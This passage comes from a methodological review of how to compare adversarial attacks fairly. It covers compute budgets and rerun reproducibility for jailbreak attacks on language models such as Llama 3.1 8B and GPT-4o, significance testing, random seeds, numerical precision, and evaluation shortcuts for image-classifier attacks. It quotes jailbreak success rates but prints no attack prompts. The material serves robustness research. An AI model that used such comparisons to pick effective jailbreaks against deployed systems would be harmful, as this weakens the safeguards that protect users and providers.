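The FLOP totals also depend on whether they include the judge, which reads about 2,000 tokens per step, whereas the target writes about 250. If both models have 8 billion parameters, the judge accounts for almost 90% of the computation in a template step. Counting it makes attacks that need little computation look more alike than they would to an attacker who reads the responses in person. The absolute figures also call for some caution, because the formula gives about 36 TFLOPs for such a step, yet Ehghaghi and colleagues report reaching a 50% success rate on one 8-billion-parameter model with only 9.2 TFLOPs.

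He et al. prefer target calls as the main unit of budget. Every attack without access to the weights has to call the target, and the calls are easy to count. Providers also limit how many calls a user can make, and they may suspend accounts that send harmful requests. FLOPs are usually unknown for closed models.

But like query counts for image attacks, counts of target calls leave out the attacker's own computation. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, Search A needed one target call and an average of 17.5 calls to its search model. Search C needed 13 target calls but only 7.1 calls to the search model. Search A is better if calls to the target take a lot of computation, and Search C may be better if calls to the search model do.

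The choice of unit should therefore depend on what limits the group. For a model hosted on the provider's servers, the natural measure is the number of calls to the target model. A group that runs every model on its own graphics card also needs to compare computation or running time. On one L40S card with 48 GB of memory, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour for templates or model-driven search on 200 requests, and three to ten hours for gradient search.

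### How closely do reruns match published rates?

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published papers into working code, then reran 30 attacks with the papers' own settings as far as possible. The rerun success rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

That average is much smaller than many of the individual differences because high and low results cancel out. Individual reruns ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the average difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. The procedure also favoured high results, because the agents tried to repair attacks that came out more than ten points too low but not those that came out too high. Fang and colleagues kept a repaired version only if its rate was at least as high as before.

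Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. Two of the attacks were originally tested on the same collection of requests, with GPT-4o as both target and judge. In the reruns, the first attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 79.2%, while the second's rose from 68.0% to 88.0%. The first attack had no usable official code. Fang and colleagues attribute the second attack's gain partly to stronger retries, so the rerun may have given it more chances than the original did.

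In a separate test of five attacks, the average success rate was 86.3% when the agents could read the official code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. The published average was 77.0%. For one attack, access to the code raised the success rate by 48.6 points. A group that rebuilds a baseline from its description alone could therefore make a strong attack look weak.

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten targets with one judge. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample several candidates had an average success rate of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for those that revise their prompts using the target's responses. On GPT-4, the sampling attacks averaged 45.0% and the revising attacks 71.5%. Each attack kept its default settings, so this comparison doesn't show which approach would succeed more often with equal numbers of calls.

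An exact rerun may be impossible if the target is a hosted model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left such models out because providers often update or withdraw them without notice and sending harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions. Fang and colleagues add that a hosted model may respond differently even with the same settings.

Choosing a dated version helps only while the provider still offers it. He and colleagues used dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro they used the version available through their interface at the time. If a later group gets a different success rate on one of those two models, it may not be able to tell whether the model changed or its own code is wrong. Researchers can use a new judge to score saved responses to the old attacks, but they can't try a new attack on a model that is no longer available. With an open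 model, a group can keep a copy of the weights and run both attacks on the same model years later.

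## How large must a difference be before a small experiment can detect it?

The comparisons so far used anything from 50 requests to a full test set of 10,000 images. If two attacks differ by ten points on 50 requests, the choice of requests may explain the whole gap, but sampling is very unlikely to explain a gap that large on 5,000 images.

### The margin around one success rate

Write 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If an attack's true success rate is p, the result for one randomly chosen input has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent inputs divides the variance by n, so the measured rate has a standard error of

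√( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

| Inputs | Margin at a 50% rate | Margin at a 90% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. The formula fails near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives a margin of zero for an attack that never succeeds. If an attack fails on all of 500 images, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because an attack with that rate has a 5% chance of failing on all 500. With 50 images, the true rate could be almost 6%.

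These margins assume a sample from a very large population. A group checking a published result on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/10,000), where n is the number of images sampled. This makes little difference for 1,000 images but cuts the margin by 29% for 5,000. If the group attacks all 10,000, the check has no sampling error. Using more images reduces only sampling error, so an attack that stops too early will still appear weaker than it is.

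### Running both attacks on the same images

Some images are easy or hard to attack regardless of which attack is used. When two attacks run on separate samples, one may look better because it got easier images. Running both on the same images removes this source of error.

Suppose attacks A and B run on the same 1,000 images, and 40 images fool the model only under A and 20 only under B. A leads by 2 points. The other 940 images, on which both attacks succeed or both fail, don't affect the gap. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the 60 remaining images would be equally likely to favour A or B. The difference between the two counts would then have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √60, so

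z = (40 − 20) / √60 ≈ 2.6

This is McNemar's test. Equally strong attacks would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about 1% of the time. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

If each attack were run on a separate sample of 1,000 images and succeeded about 50% of the time, the standard error of the difference between the two attacks' success rates would be √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 2.2 points. The same 2-point lead would give z ≈ 0.9, and two equally strong attacks would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

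For planning, the number of shared images that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap g is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 · d / g²

where d is the share of images on which only one attack succeeds. With g at 2 points and d at 6%, this comes to about 1,200 images. With separate samples and rates near 50%, each attack would need nearly 10,000.

In very small tests, an exact p-value is better. If five inputs favour A and none favours B, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 6.25%. With six, it is 3.1%. A lead of fewer than six inputs is therefore never significant at the 5% level in this test. With 50 inputs, a significant lead must be at least 12 percentage points.

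### Checking a published gap without the image-level results

The paired test requires a record of which inputs each attack succeeded on, but papers often report only success rates. These rates still limit how weak the evidence can be, because the number of inputs on which only one attack succeeds can't exceed the two attacks' combined number of failures.

In the transfer tests by Zhao and colleagues, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded on 162 more of the 5,000 images than diverse inputs with one copy. The attacks failed on 1,569 and 1,731 images respectively, so there are at most 3,300 images on which only one of them failed. The z-score is therefore at least 162/√3,300, or 2.8, and the lead is statistically significant no matter how much the failures overlap.

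The same check is inconclusive for the comparison of jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B by He and colleagues, where repeated sampling succeeded on nine more of the 200 requests than Search B did. Sampling failed on eight requests and Search B on 17. If they never failed on the same request, z is 9/√25, or 1.8, which is not significant. If Search B also failed on all eight requests that sampling failed on, the two methods differ on only nine requests, sampling succeeded on all nine, and the p-value is 0.4%. Both methods probably did fail on some of the same requests, so the lead may well be more than luck in the choice of requests, but only the results for each request could confirm this.

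### When many attacks are close together

A ranking of 20 attacks contains 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally strong, about nine or ten pairs would still pass a 5% test by chance. Holm's correction addresses this with stricter thresholds. With m tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 5%/m, the next smallest below 5%/(m − 1), and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. A's 2-point lead over B has a p-value of about 1%. If that is the smallest p-value, the lead would pass in a comparison of three attacks, which has three pairs and a threshold of 1.7%, but fail in a comparison of four, which has six pairs and a threshold of 0.8%.

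The correction makes significance especially hard to reach in experiments with few units. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested attacks on networks that classify brain signals, using data from nine people. It averaged the results for each person and compared those averages with a paired test. The smallest p-value this test can give with nine people is 2/2⁹, or 0.39%, which occurs when all nine differ in the same direction. In one comparison of how two kinds of compression affect a network's gradients, the corrected p-value was 1.56%, four times that minimum. With 13 comparisons, even a difference in the same direction for all nine people would fail Holm's first step at the 5% level.

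Corrected tests also show which places in a ranking are settled. An attack's best possible rank is one more than the number of attacks that significantly beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of attacks minus the number it significantly beats. In this made-up example, five attacks run on the same 1,000 images, and for every pair there are 60 images on which only one of the two succeeds.

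| Attack | Success rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.0% | 1 to 3 |
| B | 61.2% | 1 to 4 |
| C | 60.6% | 1 to 4 |
| D | 59.4% | 2 to 4 |
| E | 57.0% | 5 |

Only E's place in the ranking is certain. Without the last column, the table would seem to give a clear order, but a rerun on new images could easily put B or C first.

A bootstrap leads to similar conclusions without a separate test for each pair of attacks. The program draws 1,000 images at random, with replacement, from the original 1,000. It keeps every attack's result for each drawn image, which preserves the pairing, and ranks the attacks again. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of an attack's ranks form its interval. In the example, B finishes ahead of A in about 14% of the draws. The bootstrap reuses stored results, so it needs no further passes through the model. When attacks are almost tied, bootstrap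 intervals for ranks can be unreliable, and the corrected tests are safer.

A difference too small to be significant on one model may still be consistent across many. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared loss functions for 100-step PGD, including T-MIFPE, which it proposed, and its predecessor MIFPE. On 15 CIFAR-10 defences with a perturbation limit of 8/255, T-MIFPE gave lower robust accuracy than MIFPE on 12 and tied on three. Eight of those 12 differences were three images or fewer out of 10,000, so none of the eight would be significant alone. T-MIFPE would be very unlikely to lead on 12 defences and trail on none if the two loss functions were equally good and the defences independent. But the defences were tested on the same images and many have similar architectures, so the evidence is weaker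 than 12 independent results would be. On the two ImageNet models, MIFPE was slightly ahead. T-MIFPE is probably a little stronger on CIFAR-10, but the difference would rarely matter when choosing an attack.

### Variation between random seeds

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. Its effect on a comparison depends on whether the program makes separate choices for each image or uses the same ones for all images.

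PGD draws a new random starting point for every image, so the effects of chance largely average out over a large test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images each have a 50% chance of fooling the model in any one run, and the other 900 have the same outcome in every run. The success rate would then have a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points across seeds.

A generator attack is different, because the seed affects the training of the one network that produces every perturbation. An unlucky seed can weaken the attack on all the images, and testing more images doesn't correct this.

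Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this variation in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. They trained generators on ImageNet and used them to attack classifiers for other kinds of images. They tested the basic attack, BIA, and two additions to it: DA, which gives more weight to important image features, and RN, which varies the colour statistics of the training images. They then repeated the training with five more seeds. The table shows the accuracy of one type of target network on photographs of birds and aircraft. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

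| Images | Attack | Published | Range over five more seeds | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | BIA with DA | 40.27% | 39.96–41.92% | 41.10% |
| Birds | BIA with DA and RN | 40.46% | 38.78–43.56% | 41.13% |
| Aircraft | BIA with DA | 47.91% | 48.15–49.08% | 48.67% |
| Aircraft | BIA with DA and RN | 37.01% | 36.00–38.07% | 36.92% |

On the bird images, the two attacks are about equally likely to do better. Of the 25 ways to pair one new seed of each attack, the version with RN does better in 12 and the version without it in 13. The standard deviation between seeds is 2.2 points for the version with RN, while the standard error from about 5,700 test images is less than 0.7, so another training run would be more informative than more bird images. On the aircraft images, adding RN lowers accuracy by almost 12 points, and the direction is the same for every seed.

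The published figures don't look like they were chosen as the best of several runs. Across all four versions of the attack and eight datasets, the published result was the best of the six in 7 of 32 cases, and chance alone would give about five.

### A software problem that was really a sampling problem

Newer software can change a result even if the images and seeds stay the same, but researchers can also mistake ordinary sampling error for an effect of the software. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (*Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, 2024) tried to rerun a benchmark that compares methods for proving images safe from attack, from Li, Xie and Li (*SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2020).

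The code needed an old version of TensorFlow that doesn't work with Python 3.8 or later, and its other requirements conflicted with the driver for a new RTX 4090 graphics card. Moulton and colleagues switched to an older card with 8 GB of memory, but one command crashed when it tried to use 18.5 GB. In the end, they ran 16 of the tests.

They then compared the accuracy of one network, trained in five different ways, with the published figures. The largest gap was 7.87 points, on unaltered MNIST images. They attributed such gaps to changes in software.

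The benchmark's results page, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, suggests a simpler explanation. The published figures that Moulton and colleagues used cover the whole test set, but the benchmark runs its methods on a fixed random sample of 100 images. The page also lists the network's accuracy on that sample.

| Training method | Published, whole test set | Published, 100 images | Rerun in 2024 |
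|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.05% | 95% | 95% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 98.00% | 98% | 98% |
| Certified, limit 0.1 | 96.89% | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.3 | 83.27% | 78% | 78% |
| Certified, limit 0.3 | 35.87% | 28% | 28% |

The rerun matches the 100-image results exactly. With 100 images, an accuracy of 35.87% has a standard error of 4.8 points, so a gap of 7.87 points could plausibly be due to chance. The newer setup made most of the benchmark hard to run, but there is no sign that it changed these accuracies.

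Comparing predictions image by image would have settled the question. Sampling error can't cause a difference when the weights and images are the same, so even one changed prediction points to the software, the hardware or the image preparation.

### Numerical precision

Running a model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers saves memory and often time, but the rounding can affect some attacks more than others. The gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss vanishes on very confident models, and Yu and colleagues show that this happens much sooner at 16 bits. The gradient depends on terms of the form e⁻ˣ, where x is the gap between the correct class's logit and a wrong one's. These terms become exactly zero when x exceeds about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic, but about 16.6 in the usual 16-bit format, FP16.

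If every wrong class has a logit more than 16.6 below that of the correct class, the gradient of a cross-entropy loss computed entirely in FP16 is zero. The DLR loss has no exponentials, so it avoids this problem. Lower precision could therefore put an attack that uses the DLR loss ahead of one that uses cross-entropy, even if the order is reversed in 32-bit arithmetic. This is a prediction from the mathematics, and common software reduces the risk by computing the loss itself in 32 bits.

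Rescaling the logits, which fixed PGD's failure in Croce and Hein's test, can have a large effect. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 79.1% under 100-step PGD with cross-entropy loss. Dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest, as MIFPE does, lowered it to 40.2%.

A second risk is computing an attack at one precision and scoring it at another. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, tested this on speech recognition. They altered 100 recordings so that a model would transcribe each one as a chosen false sentence. One attack was an audio version of C&W, and the other started from its results and made the added noise harder to hear. Two models were trained and attacked in 32 bits. The table shows how many recordings still produced the exact false sentence when these models ran in FP16 or in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range but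 fewer digits than FP16.

| Model | Attack | 32-bit | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | C&W | 100 | 72 | 17 |
| CTC | Harder to hear | 100 | 64 | 16 |
| Transformer | C&W | 100 | 65 | 43 |
| Transformer | Harder to hear | 100 | 93 | 71 |

The CTC model's word error rate on unaltered speech stayed between 2.04% and 2.05% at all three precisions, so checking its ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The two attacks tie in 32-bit arithmetic, but in FP16 the second leads by 28 recordings on the transformer. On the CTC model it trails by eight, a difference that may be due to chance.

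Low precision alone did not stop the attacks. When Pizarro and colleagues trained, attacked and tested a CTC model entirely in FP16 or entirely in BF16, the attacks succeeded on all 100 recordings.

Rehman and Shafique found much smaller effects with brain signals. Under PGD, one network's accuracy was 22.8% in 32-bit arithmetic and 22.6% in a simulated 8-bit version. Examples computed on either version were more than 99% as effective on the other, measured by the drop in accuracy. The attacks' different goals may explain much of the contrast with speech. PGD only had to produce a wrong label and could use the full perturbation limit, whereas C&W had to produce an exact sentence and was designed to keep the change small, so a slight numerical shift could undo it.

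When Rehman and Shafique's two networks ran on real low-precision hardware, their accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the simulation, but 2% to 5% of individual predictions differed. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average. They might not affect two attacks equally, though, which matters when only half a point separates the attacks. A group that computes attacks in 16 bits should therefore score the saved examples again in 32 bits, which takes one forward pass per image.

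## Which savings leave the comparison intact?

Researchers comparing two white-box attacks can often skip more than half of the computation and still get exactly the same success rates. Some other cuts only make the result less certain, while others help one attack more than the other.

| Saving | Effect on a comparison of white-box attacks |
|---|---|
| Skip images that the model already misclassifies | None, unless a change from one wrong label to another counts as a success |
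| Stop at the first success | None at a fixed perturbation limit |
| Stop when PGD returns to an earlier image | None |
| Attack a random subset of the images | More noise |
| Repeat the runs with fewer random seeds | More noise |
| Use fewer steps, restarts or image copies | Can favour one attack |
| Give up on images that look hard | Can favour one attack |
| Reuse layer outputs between steps | Can favour one attack |
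| Run the costly attack only where the cheap one failed | Leaves the two attacks unranked |

### Stopping at the first success

At a fixed perturbation limit, an attack succeeds if it ever finds an image that fools the model, so further steps can't change the result once it has found one. Checking for success takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass each step needs for its gradient also gives the model's current label.

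Stopping an attack at its first success saves more computation when the attack fools more images. Suppose an attack is allowed 100 steps on each of 1,000 images and fools 600 of them, after five steps on average. Stopping early takes 3,000 steps for those images and 40,000 for the rest, a total of 43,000 instead of 100,000. If the model is more robust and the attack fools only 300 images, also after five steps on average, the total is 71,500. The program has to remove finished images from the batch, or the graphics card will keep processing them. Removing them can also change the random numbers that the remaining images receive, which adds a little noise to the results unless each image has its own seed.

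A smallest-change attack can't stop at its first success if the group wants the whole curve of success rate against change size, because the first change that succeeds is usually larger than necessary and later steps shrink it.

Transfer attacks are a more serious exception. Suya and colleagues found that they can fool the surrogates long before success on the target stops rising. If an attack stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, its image has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary, and more steps might have made it fool the target too. This rule also gives slower attacks more steps, so one attack might get two steps and another 30. Stopping when the *target* gives a wrong label would avoid this, but a real attacker can't see when that happens.

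Early stopping ends a jailbreak attack once one judge counts a response as a success. If a second judge rejects that response, there are no later responses to score. A group that plans to compare judges should therefore let every attack use all its attempts.

### Running the costly attack only on the survivors

AutoAttack saves computation by running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. Suppose the first attack takes 20 steps per image and fools 600 of 1,000 images, and the second takes 500 steps on each of the remaining 400. The first attack uses 20,000 steps and the second 200,000. The total of 220,000 is less than half the 500,000 steps needed to run the second attack on all 1,000 images.

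If a fast attack fools 600 of 1,000 images, and a slow attack run only on the remaining 400 fools 50 of them, the model's robust accuracy is at most 35%. Running both attacks on every image would give the same figure. But this doesn't show which attack fools more images, because the slow one was never run on the other 600. Its total could be anywhere from 50 to 650, so it could be above or below the fast attack's 600.

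Croce and Hein avoided this problem by listing the robust accuracy under each attack separately, next to the combined figure for AutoAttack.

Stopping at the first success removes most of the reason for the shortcut, because when a fast attack succeeds on an image, a slow one will often need only a few steps to succeed too. Suppose the slow attack succeeds on 588 of the 600 images in five steps on average and fails on the other 12. Those 600 images add only 8,940 step computations, about 4% of the 220,000. The group can now rank the attacks, with 638 successes for the slow one and 600 for the fast one.

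If the more compute-intensive attack has to run to the end on every image, the group can try it on a random 100 of the 600, which takes 50,000 step computations. If it fails on two of them, it is unlikely to fail on more than about 42 of the 600, so its 50 extra successes still put it ahead on this set of images.

### Giving up on hard images

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, saved computation by abandoning the images that looked hardest to attack. At each restart, their method drops the images with the lowest loss, removing a larger share each time, and uses the saved steps on the rest. It also uses earlier successes to choose better starting points. On nearly 50 defences, it found lower robust accuracy than existing methods with about a tenth of the iterations.

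This works well for estimating a model's robustness, since anyone can check the successes. It is riskier as a shared rule for comparing attacks, because it can drop images that an attack would have broken later. Liu and colleagues found that the losses of images the attack eventually broke could rank anywhere in the top 60% after 100 iterations and reached the top 5% only later. Two attacks with different losses would also drop different images.

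Scionis and colleagues describe a safer way to stop early when comparing defences. They first attack a new defence with 4,000 passes per image. If its robust accuracy is lower at every perturbation limit than that of an established defence attacked with 12,000 passes, they can reject it, because the remaining 8,000 passes could only lower its accuracy further.

The same reasoning applies to two white-box attacks. If attack A fools the model on more images in 50 steps than attack B does in 500, running A for another 450 steps can't reduce its lead, so the group can skip them. This requires the short run to match the start of the long one, which rules out APGD because its step sizes depend on the total number of steps planned.

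### AutoAttack without its last two attacks

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes by attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a single RTX A6000 graphics card. Three of the four target models were robust: a WideResNet-28-10, a smaller PreActResNet-18 and a transformer called XCiT-L12. The fourth was a ResNet-18 with the k-winners-take-all defence, which makes gradients a poor guide for an attack.

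The table gives the success rate at 8/255 over all 1,000 images, with the average number of passes per image in brackets. The attacks used random starts and did not average gradients over random transformations.

| Target | APGD, standard loss | Both APGD attacks | Both, plus FAB | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% (196) | 32.2% (1,440) | 32.2% (3,290) | 32.2% (6,683) |
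| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% (186) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.4% (5,791) |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.0% (195) | 41.9% (1,261) | 42.0% (2,844) | 42.0% (5,746) |
| k-winners-take-all | 65.6% (142) | 76.7% (610) | 76.7% (1,210) | 86.3% (1,766) |

On the first three models, the two APGD attacks needed about 22% of the passes and missed at most one image in 1,000. On the k-winners-take-all model, they missed 96 images that the gradient-free Square Attack then broke. The shortfall was between 9.6 and 10.9 points in all four combinations of random starts and gradient averaging that Melis and colleagues tried.

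Even the full suite can miss many successful attacks on this kind of model. It failed on 13.7% of the images, whereas the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues failed on almost none for the version they tested.

FAB added almost nothing on any of the four models, but it ran only on images that both APGD attacks had failed to break. The table doesn't show how many of the other images FAB could have broken, so these results don't establish that it is a weak attack.

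Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the full suite where a defence may be hiding its gradients. A group can test for hidden gradients by running Square Attack on a small random sample of the images that survive the earlier attacks. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack broke 41% of these survivors, so the chance of seeing no success in a sample of 20 would have been less than one in 10,000. On the WideResNet, testing 20 survivors would take only 3% of the passes that Square Attack used on all 678.

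### Forty steps and a quarter of the images

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), Wang cut AutoAttack down in other ways to test a new defence on one RTX 4090. The defence replaces a network's final layer with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. Wang reduced the steps from 100 to 40, left out FAB and, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, used a fixed random quarter of the test images.

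Wang argues that attacks usually break vulnerable images in fewer than 100 steps and that extra steps rarely break the robust ones. Wang also cites *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) as a precedent for using 40 steps and omitting FAB. The measured accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on the public RobustBench leaderboard. Wang says this doesn't affect the comparisons, because every model faced the same attack.

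Using a quarter of the images only adds noise, and omitting FAB is probably harmless, given the results from Melis and colleagues. The cut to 40 steps is harder to defend, even though every model got the same number. Equal settings are fair only if attacks on the different models need about the same number of steps, and *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* shows that this number can differ widely. Of the images that the transformer ViT-B/16 classified correctly before the attack, 60.1% were still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD, but only 8.4% after 200. For another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, the same change lowered the share by only two points.

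Neither of those networks was adversarially trained. Four adversarially trained models in the same study lost no accuracy, though the perturbation limit was small. Wang started from adversarially trained networks, so the original versions probably lose little accuracy when the attack runs for 100 steps instead of 40.

The new final layer is the bigger concern. Wang explains that it can hide gradients and make the output change abruptly, and therefore also attacks two substitute versions of the model and keeps Square Attack. These precautions help, but they don't show that 40 steps are enough for the new layer. The 0.5-point difference doesn't show this either, because only the original models have leaderboard scores.

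The reported gains range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. A gain of 5.6 points could remain under a somewhat stronger attack, but a gain of 0.4 points on 2,500 images is only ten images. Attacking one original network and its modified version with both 40 and 100 steps, on the same few hundred images, would show whether the shorter attack favours the new defence.

### Reusing computations between steps

Hou and colleagues save computation within each step. As an attack converges, the image changes less with each step, so each layer of the network receives almost the same input as in the step before. The relative change in the last layer's input fell from 39% at the start of the attack to 7% four steps later on an ordinary ResNet-18, and from 6.5% to 0.6% on an adversarially trained version.

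Their version of PGD, Spiking-PGD, recomputes a layer only when its input has changed enough:

oₜ = oₜ₋₁ if ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖ < ρ, otherwise oₜ = A(aₜ)

Here aₜ is the layer's input at step t, oₜ is its output, and A is the layer's computation. The threshold ρ sets how much change the attack ignores. A higher threshold skips more work but makes the gradient less accurate.

A reused output doesn't depend on the layer's current input, so standard software gives that input a gradient of zero in the backward pass. The attack can't use this gradient to work out how to change the image. Hou and colleagues pass the gradient back through the layer as if its output had just been recomputed. Without this correction, the attack was much weaker at low computing budgets.

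Spiking-PGD beat the older image attacks when given the same amount of computation. It also beat PGD at most computing budgets on two citation graphs, where the attack changes links between papers instead of pixel values. It saved more computation at smaller perturbation limits, where the layers' inputs change less.

"Equal cost" here refers to the share of layer operations the attack carries out in full, not to running time. A reused layer skips its forward computation, but the correction still requires a backward computation. If both take equally long, skipping 80% of the forward work saves only 40% of the total time. The lead could therefore be smaller in seconds, especially because the program also has to store old outputs and check how much each input has changed.

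Reusing outputs also changes the gradients, so Spiking-PGD is a different attack from PGD, not just a faster way to run it. A group that uses the shortcut for its own attack but not for the baselines can't tell whether a lead comes from the attack or the shortcut. The obvious missing baseline is MI-FGSM, the strongest of the older attacks, run with the same reuse of outputs.

### A procedure for one modest graphics card

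A pilot on about 100 random images, kept out of the main test, can show how many steps each attack needs. The group runs every attack for 500 steps and records the step at which it first succeeds on each image. If the attack succeeds on no more than one additional image in the last 250 steps, its success rate has probably levelled off. An attack that plans its step sizes in advance, such as APGD, needs separate runs of, say, 50, 100 and 200 steps.

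Each model needs its own pilot. In the Margin-Drop study, the survival rate after ten steps was almost uncorrelated with how much a network would lose by 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006 across 42 networks). Another statistic from the same short run had a correlation of 0.81 with that loss. It is the extra reduction in the correct class's lead from ten-step PGD compared with a one-step attack, divided by the reduction that a linear approximation predicts.

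This statistic can help a group choose which networks to test with long runs. Testing all 42 networks took 2.15 GPU-hours with 10 steps and 41.03 with 200. Seventeen of them lost at least 20 points in the longer test. All 11 networks chosen by this statistic were among those 17, compared with five of the 11 chosen by survival rate.

An attack's results can level off even when the attack is weak. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) ran 50-step PGD with 1,000 restarts on one model. Robust accuracy stopped falling but stayed above AutoAttack's 50.88%. On the same model, a single 100-step run of GAMA-PGD, another gradient attack, reduced robust accuracy to 51.40%. If a baseline levels off at a much higher robust accuracy than another attack reaches, the baseline's loss or step size may be wrong.

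Every attack should get the same tuning effort. For example, the group could try three step sizes and two losses for each attack, choose the best combination on the pilot images and then keep it fixed. Trying 30 settings for a new attack and only the default for each baseline would give the new attack an unfair advantage. The settings tried should include any that the original paper recommends.

The main test needs several perturbation limits, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. If computation is short, using fewer images is often better than dropping all but one limit. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, runs AutoAttack at several limits on 1,024 images. Starting with the smallest limit saves more work, because a perturbed image that fools the model at 2/255 is also valid at 4/255 and 8/255. The group can count it as a success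 at the larger limits without running the attack again, provided the same rule applies to every attack. The rates at those limits may then be slightly higher than in separate runs, which might miss a few of these successes.

For white-box attacks, a reasonable set of targets is a robust convolutional network, a robust transformer and a model with unreliable gradients. Running five attacks with 100 PGD-like steps on 1,000 images at three limits takes 3 million passes per model. At the speeds Melis and colleagues recorded for APGD, this would take about 6 minutes on the PreActResNet-18, 19 on the WideResNet and 55 on the XCiT-L12. A card four times slower could finish all three in under six hours without early stopping, not counting tuning.

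The group should plot success rate against the number of passes, with a separate curve for each attack, model and perturbation limit. If two curves cross, readers can see which attack succeeds more often at their own budget.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast methods of adversarial training, reports GPU time, peak memory, and the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. A comparison of attacks should report the same measurements, along with:

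- the exact model weights and their accuracy on unaltered images;
- the list of test images and the rule for counting successes;
- the perturbation limits and the pixel scale;
- the code version, loss, step size, steps, restarts and image copies for each attack;
- the forward and backward passes actually used;
- every setting tried during tuning, including those that did worse;
- the numerical precision and the model of graphics card;
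- the first successful step, if any, for each image under each attack.

The last item takes up very little space and lets other groups redraw the curves, change the counting rule or run a paired test without repeating the attacks.
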